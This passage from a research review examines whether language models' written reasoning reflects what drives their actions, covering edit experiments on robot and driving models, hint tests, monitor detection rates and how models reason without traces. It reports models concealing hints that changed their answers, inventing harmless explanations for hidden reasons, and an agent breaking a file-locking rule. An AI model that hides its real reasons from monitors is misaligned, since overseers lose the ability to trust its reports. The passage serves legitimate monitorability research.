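Mouseli and Moayedi list several limits. The environment is small, both models come from one developer, and the full history always stays in the prompt, whereas many real agents summarise or delete old observations. Their comparison of agents with and without reasoning doesn't hold the amount of computation fixed. The transplants and controls cover only single decisions, and the complete runs vary only whether reasoning is present and how much of it remains, so Mouseli and Moayedi did not follow any one edit to the end of a run.

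### Edited reasoning in a simulated robot

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) did follow edits through whole runs. They studied robot models that take in camera images and an instruction, write a short reasoning text, and then output movement commands. One model, DeepThinkVLA, controls a simulated arm that handles household objects. The model writes new reasoning before each set of ten movement commands.

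The researchers ran the same 100 episodes with the model's reasoning altered. They replaced it with corrected reasoning or gibberish, removed it, or reversed one type of claim, for instance by changing "grasp" to "release". The last column gives the share of edited ten-command blocks in which the gripper command differed from the original run.

| Reasoning supplied | Task success | Different gripper command |
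|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 0.0% |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Claims about what the arm holds reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object names changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Choice of action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in task success is statistically significant, and the 95% intervals rule out a drop of more than about 5 percentage points in any condition. The original policy succeeded in 86 episodes, so the success rate could have fallen a long way if the text had been harmful. The arm's success on these tasks therefore depended little on the content of the reasoning, or on whether there was any.

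Karnik and colleagues infer from the gripper commands that the actions do depend on the reasoning. But they don't report how often the commands change when the model is rerun with its reasoning unedited. The 0.0% for the original reasoning appears to compare the original runs with themselves. If a second set of unedited runs differed from the first in 18% of blocks, removing the reasoning would have added less than one percentage point to that difference.

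Corrected reasoning, a reversed choice of action and no reasoning at all are very different conditions, yet all three gave rates close to 19%, which could be the background rate at which any two runs differ. Reversing claims about what the arm holds gave a higher rate, but the reversals applied only to blocks that contained a claim of the relevant type, so the rates do not all cover the same moments.

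If the policy and simulator are fully deterministic, an unedited rerun would match exactly, so any disagreement would show that the edit had some effect. The disagreement rate would still be hard to interpret, because once one edited command moves the arm differently, later camera images also differ, and that alone may change when the gripper closes. To measure the direct effect, the researchers could restore a saved state, supply each text in turn and compare only the next ten commands. Unedited runs from the same starting points would give the baseline for the total effect.

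A larger comparison by Karnik and colleagues has the same gap. They trained a second model to steer DeepThinkVLA toward correct reasoning, and ran 1,509 episodes with and without it. Steering raised the accuracy of claims about what the arm was holding from 69% to 90%, but task success barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. With steering, 68 episodes changed from failure to success and 77 from success to failure. The researchers attribute these changes to the reasoning, but two unsteered runs might also have differed in many of the 145 episodes.

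### Better reasoning in a simulated car

Steering had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. The share of correct reasoning rose from 76% to 90%. On 300 difficult clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32, a statistically significant drop. Statements about braking more than doubled, and the total reduction in speed that followed them nearly tripled.

This is better evidence of dependence than the gripper results, because the behavior changed in the direction the text implied. But it is weaker than the drop in collisions suggests. The researchers called a clip difficult if the unsteered car strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. Some of those runs were probably unlucky, so a second unsteered run would have stayed closer to the route on average. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, so they rose from 98 to 104 on the clips outside the difficult group. Rerunning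 the unsteered car would show how much of each change is chance.

### Switching the reasoning off

Comparing runs with and without reasoning avoids many of these difficulties. The experimenter applies the same outcome map to both sets of runs, so the method works for any outcome, from a letter to a finished piece of software. The experimenter doesn't have to choose a sentence to edit, align the steps of two runs or see the raw trace, but the developer must let users turn the reasoning off. Twenty complete 40-step runs in each condition take 1,600 agent steps, about a tenth as many as resampling every step would take.

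As in the tests on code, the result is less specific because removing the written reasoning also removes the extra computation. In the file task, the control with dots was needed to show that length alone was not enough.

An agent may make up for the missing reasoning in other ways. Qwen3-8B checked files 2.96 times per episode without reasoning and 1.5 to 1.65 times with it. Checking gave the agent information it might otherwise have worked out from the history. Agents that can write longer replies may move their reasoning into the reply or into comments in their code, so the experimenter has to look for it there. Mouseli and Moayedi prevented this by allowing only a short command.

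Removing the reasoning and supplying misleading reasoning can give very different results, as with Liu and colleagues' household agents. In the first transplant experiment, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 114 pairs when it had no reasoning, but in 43 after misleading reasoning. Even if removing the reasoning doesn't change an outcome, the reasoning may still influence that outcome when it is present.

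### How much models can do without written reasoning

The most capable models now solve hard problems without writing any reasoning. In tests for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this on mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, the best earlier model in the tests could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

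*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds a similar level on a wider set of tasks, including puzzles and multistep look-ups. It estimates the model's time horizon without written reasoning, which is the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and few were hard enough to show its limit. A forecast from data up to April 2026 predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

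Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link this ability to how well a model predicts text after its initial training. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token in a test text)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a written trace, and that some changes in architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without a trace. As an example of a change in architecture, the post cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer,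 which passes each token through the same layers several times.

As models get better at doing tasks without written reasoning, an unchanged result after an edit to the reasoning will more often mean only that the model didn't need it. An experimenter can screen for this by first running each task with reasoning turned off. If the success rate falls sharply, but a later edit to the reasoning doesn't change the result, the model is more likely to have ignored or repaired the edited step than to have had no need for written reasoning.

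The length of an agent's run is a poor guide to whether it needs written reasoning. A 40-step task might take a person 80 minutes but only two minutes per step, and the agent can read the results of earlier steps instead of remembering them. The model could then make each decision without written reasoning, even if it could not do the whole task that way. But a time horizon measured on mathematics and puzzles may not apply to agents. A person could track the locks on four files in a few seconds, yet Qwen3-8B broke the locking rule in more than a fifth of its attempts when it could not reason first, though it is a far smaller model than GPT-6 Astra.

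## Changing the input and checking what the reasoning reports

In a hint test, the experimenter adds a hint or some other factor to the prompt, confirms that it changed the result, and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

Suppose a model writes memos recommending one of two suppliers. It recommends supplier B in 20% of runs, but in 80% when the prompt also mentions that the manager plays golf with B's owner. If the model then explains its choice only by price and delivery times, its trace leaves out a factor that affected how often it recommends B.

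The test works on any model whose full reasoning users can read, even if they cannot edit it. It still needs an outcome map to show whether the hint had an effect, because the model has nothing to report if it didn't. For the memos, the natural outcome is the recommended supplier.

Hint tests measure whether a model discloses an influence, not whether its answer depends on its written reasoning. A model could mention the golf and still recommend B just as often with its trace removed. It could also omit the golf, write an unusually harsh account of supplier A, and base its recommendation on that account. Similarly, the transplanted traces in *Thought Branches* raised the rate of the hinted answer although the hint did not appear in them.

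### Results on multiple-choice questions

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer placed in the question's metadata. When they used a hint, Claude mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. It counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Across 10,276 such cases, the disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers.

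### Free-response problems and harder clues

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* dropped multiple-choice questions because a model can reach the hinted answer without the hint. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included correct hints, a hint test would have attributed all 16 changes to them and counted the reasoning traces as unfaithful for not mentioning them. A model that can rule out two of the four options will also guess the right answer half the time.

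METR instead collected 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are positive whole numbers. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. A model is very unlikely to guess such an answer. A small fixed set of answers is a disadvantage in this kind of test because it makes a correct guess more likely.

The filter still lets some solvable problems through. A problem that a model solves 10% of the time has a 35% chance of going unsolved in ten attempts. METR acknowledges that a few traces it labelled unfaithful may come from runs where the model really solved the problem.

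METR also made some of its 131 clues harder to use. Anthropic's hints stated the answer outright, so the model didn't need to write anything about them. One of METR's clues instead gives the answer, 4,056, as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR had each model try to decode them without any reasoning and recorded how often it succeeded.

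The researchers used two standards of disclosure. Under the strict standard, the model has to acknowledge the clue. Under the relaxed standard, the model only has to show every major step of working the clue out, even if it gives a false story about where the numbers came from. A model that claims to have seen "7 + 8 × 2" in a dream and then calculates 23 fails the strict standard but meets the relaxed one.

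Models often failed the strict standard, even on hard clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning.

METR then tested whether a monitor, OpenAI's o3, could detect that a model had used a clue. The monitor saw the problem, the trace and the output, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those in which it did not. Even for clues that the models could decode without reasoning, it caught about 99%. A trace can therefore make the use of a clue obvious even when the model doesn't acknowledge the clue, for example when the model gives up on a problem and then suddenly produces the right number.

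These figures may not carry over to ordinary monitoring. The model could not solve the problems used in the runs with clues but could solve those used in the runs without, so the detector may have responded partly to the difference in difficulty. METR also had to tell the models forcefully to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. False alarms would also matter more in practice. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about 79% of this detector's alarms would be false.

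### Newer models

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested the same idea on 11 newer models. They repeated a Google DeepMind experiment that resembles METR's but uses multiple-choice science questions. The simple hint was a wrong answer placed in the metadata. The complex hint was a rule for computing the answer's letter, such as adding the positions of two letters and taking the remainder after dividing by four.

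Simple hints made models more likely to choose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The increase over the no-hint rate ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. Some models may have been unable to decode the complex hints, and others may have declined to follow them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

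The questions had only four options, so a model that did not know the answer could pick the hinted one by chance. Dhoot and Hao therefore kept only the questions that each model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. This roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the answer implied by a complex hint, so much of the apparent hint-following had probably been chance matches. METR avoided this problem by using questions with whole-number answers.

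They also measured separately how often a model follows a hint and how often it conceals the hint when it does. The two rates were not clearly related. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 concealed them most often but followed them only moderately often. A single rate of unacknowledged hint-following would not show this difference.

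To measure how much a model needs written reasoning to use a hint, they defined

decode-necessity = accuracy in decoding the hint with reasoning − accuracy when forced to answer immediately

The need for written reasoning varied by model as well as by hint. Most of the models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even when models could decode a hint without written reasoning, they usually wrote out the steps. The concealment rate was at most 30% for every combination of model and complex hint. Dhoot and Hao suggest that training produced the habit of writing out the steps and that further training could remove it.

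METR's near-perfect result therefore applies only when a model needs to write out its reasoning to use the clue. GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning, so it could probably decode many of METR's harder clues that way.

### Crediting only what the hint caused

Even with a good outcome map, an experimenter usually cannot tell which individual runs the hint changed. In the supplier example, the model recommends B in 20% of runs without the hint, so it would have recommended B in some of the runs with the hint anyway. The experimenter therefore should not expect every trace that recommends B to cite the golf.

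The benchmark MonitorBench (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give it in full. Let X be 1 if the hint is present, Y be 1 if the output has the property being tested, and Z be 1 if a monitor concludes from the trace that the hint was a reason for the output. Then

total effect = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)

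attributable share = total effect / P(Y = 1 | X = 1)

score = the smaller of 1 and P(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) / attributable share

In the supplier example, the total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the attributable share is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so the hint must account for at least three quarters of the memos that recommend B. If the monitor finds the golf given as a reason in 45% of the traces for those memos, the score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. If it finds this in 90% of them, the ratio is 1.2, and the score is capped at 1.

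Y can be any property the experimenter can check, so the score works for a memo, a program or an agent's action as well as a letter. Bürger and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how much a patient's sex influenced diagnoses.

The score can be misleadingly high when the hint has a small effect. If the hint raises recommendations for B from 79% to 80%, the attributable share is only 1.25%, and a monitor that flags 2% of the traces by mistake gets a perfect score. A monitor that flags everything always gets a perfect score, so the experimenter also has to report how often the monitor raises false alarms when there is no hint.

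Small samples are another problem, because the score covers only questions where the hint appears to help. Suppose a hint has no effect and the model is right half the time. With four runs in each condition, the hinted runs will still have more correct answers 36% of the time, and the question will be included in the average. Wang and colleagues used four runs per condition, but their main comparison required an apparent effect in three separate settings of the model, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

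Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with looped models, the kind of architecture that GPT-6 Astra reportedly has. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than earlier models' reasoning. Wang and colleagues took a small looped model with 1.4 billion parameters and raised the number of passes through its layers from four to eight. When they told the model not to mention the hint, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score did not show such a decline on five of the eight tasks. Looped models were also no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth, so the architecture alone probably does not explain OpenAI's result.

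Guan and colleagues divide their evaluations into three types and class hint tests as intervention evaluations. The other two types are process evaluations, which check whether the reasoning trace shows steps that a correct solution requires, and outcome-property evaluations, which check whether a monitor can detect a property of the output, such as cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations of these types in 24 environments.

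### Predicting free text from an explanation

A changed input can also test whether a model's explanation of one output helps a reader predict its output for a different input. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim, a reader will expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation misled the reader about how the model answers, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

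Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a letter. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore broke each explanation into atomic units, which are single pieces of information, and checked whether those units appeared in the new output. The procedure has five steps:

1. A model produces an output and an explanation for it.
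2. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into units.
3. GPT-4 Turbo writes several new inputs to which the explanation should apply.
4. The original model produces an output for each new input.
5. Human annotators check which units appear in the new input and the new output.

An explanation applies to a new input only if all its relevant units appear there. For those inputs, the researchers calculated

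precision = units of the explanation found in the new output / all units of the explanation

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of inputs to which the explanation applies

For a news summary, one unit might be "the key event". If the new article is about the opening ceremony of the Olympics, the summary should mention the ceremony. For medical advice, the researchers used units with details about the patient to determine whether the explanation applied, and units with suggested actions to determine its precision.

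The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote its explanation either before the output, as a chain of thought, or afterwards.

| Measure | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, explanation written before | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation written after | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, explanation written before | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, explanation written after | 0.49 | 0.26 |
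| Explanations split into units correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs to which the explanation applied | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |

Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task. Summarising is a skill that a model can describe in general terms and apply to many articles. Medical advice relies on knowledge that the explanation does not spell out, and one added detail in the question can change the advice. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up longer, but if the question also mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it.

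The evaluation itself also worked less well for medicine. GPT-4 Turbo often missed details or put them in the wrong group, for example by treating a possible cause as a symptom. But when the researchers included the original explanation in the prompt for the new output, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the low medical scores come from the model's behavior and not from a fault in the scoring.

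The high score for summaries may overstate how much the explanations help. Almost any summary mentions the key event, so a reader could predict that mention without an explanation. To measure what the explanation adds, an experimenter could score the same summaries against an explanation written for an unrelated article. The method still transfers well to hint tests on free text, because a fixed list of units lets the experimenter compare outputs that are worded differently.

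### Incomplete or unfaithful

Researchers disagree about what it shows when a model's reasoning omits a hint. The position paper *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that reasoning traces can mislead readers about how a model reached its answer. In one of its illustrations, the model writes that 2 + 3 = 23 but then compares 6 with 5, so it must have corrected the sum without writing that down.

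Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model computes in parallel across many parts of its network, and a trace compresses that computation into a few sentences. The trace may omit the hint and still accurately describe other factors behind the answer.

The tests covered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, answering multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the trace did not mention the hint.

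If the model omits the hint only for lack of space, it should mention the hint more often when it has more room. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces per question and computed the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the answer changed to the hinted one, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B, and rose but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was the metadata or the black squares, the score barely rose for any model. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rising score as a sign of incompleteness and a flat score as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

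But the score rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint in only some traces. If 2 of 20 traces mention it, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 97%. A model that disclosed hints at random would produce the same increase as one that left them out for lack of space. More samples also do not give the model more room in any single trace, and a monitor normally has only one trace to read.

Other evidence suggests that lack of space is not the main reason traces omit the hint. In Anthropic's experiments, the traces that omitted it were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* tested inserted hints, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. These hints lowered the share of lists containing the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%. The researchers then asked the models directly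 why the item was missing.

| Model | Gave the inserted reason when it was plausible | Gave the inserted reason when it was extreme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The extreme reasons were declarations of hatred for humans. When asked to explain themselves, the models usually left these out and invented a harmless reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. This is the strongest reply to Zaman and Srivastava, because an answer to a direct question can be long enough to include the real reason, and compression would not explain why the models repeated extreme reasons less often than plausible ones. However, this result applies to explanations given afterwards, not to the trace itself, which contained the reason because the experimenters had put it there.

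In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that disclosure also varied with the content of the hint. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint may sometimes match the answer the model would have reached anyway, leaving it less to report.

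Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence for a narrower claim, that a trace can carry the effect of a hint it does not mention. They compared two effects on the probability p of the hinted answer:

direct effect = average of p(hinted prompt, original trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

indirect effect = average of p(original prompt, hinted trace) − p(original prompt, original trace)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and task. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints, and smaller for black squares. The indirect effects show that the traces influenced the answers, but they don't rule out rationalisation, because a trace written to justify the hinted answer would also make that answer more likely.

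They also applied other faithfulness tests to the traces that had omitted the hint. In one test, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Agreement with another test is weak support because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that most faithfulness metrics perform close to chance.

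### What counts as mentioning the hint

A hint test also needs a rule for deciding whether the trace discloses the hint, and the choice of rule can change the conclusion. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me*. A set of keyword patterns found disclosure in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases that the patterns missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. (The 74.4% is uncertain, because Young's separate rates for each type of hint imply about 82% for the keyword patterns.)

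The gap between the panel method and Claude depended heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| An answer in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The answer a grading program expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
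| An answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

For the professor's opinion, the panel method counted 883 cases as disclosure that Claude did not, while Claude counted only 2 that the panel method did not. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the question, and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword patterns detect the mention of the professor, but Claude classifies the analysis as independent and the mention as incidental.

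Each rule suits a different purpose. A bare mention is enough if a monitor only has to detect that the prompt contained a professor's opinion. Judging whether the trace is faithful requires more, because in all these cases the answer had changed to the one the professor suggested, so the claim of independent analysis is probably false in many of them.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the panel method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlated at 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 94.8% under the panel method and 74.8% under Claude, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, which also used different hints. Young recommends reporting a range across several classifiers and not comparing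 rates between papers that used different classifiers.

Young had no human labels to show which of the three classifiers was most accurate, and all three read only the text. As an alternative, Young suggests removing the parts of the trace that refer to the hint and checking whether the answer changes. That would turn the hint test into an edit test, and the experimenter would again have to allow for the model filling in what was removed.
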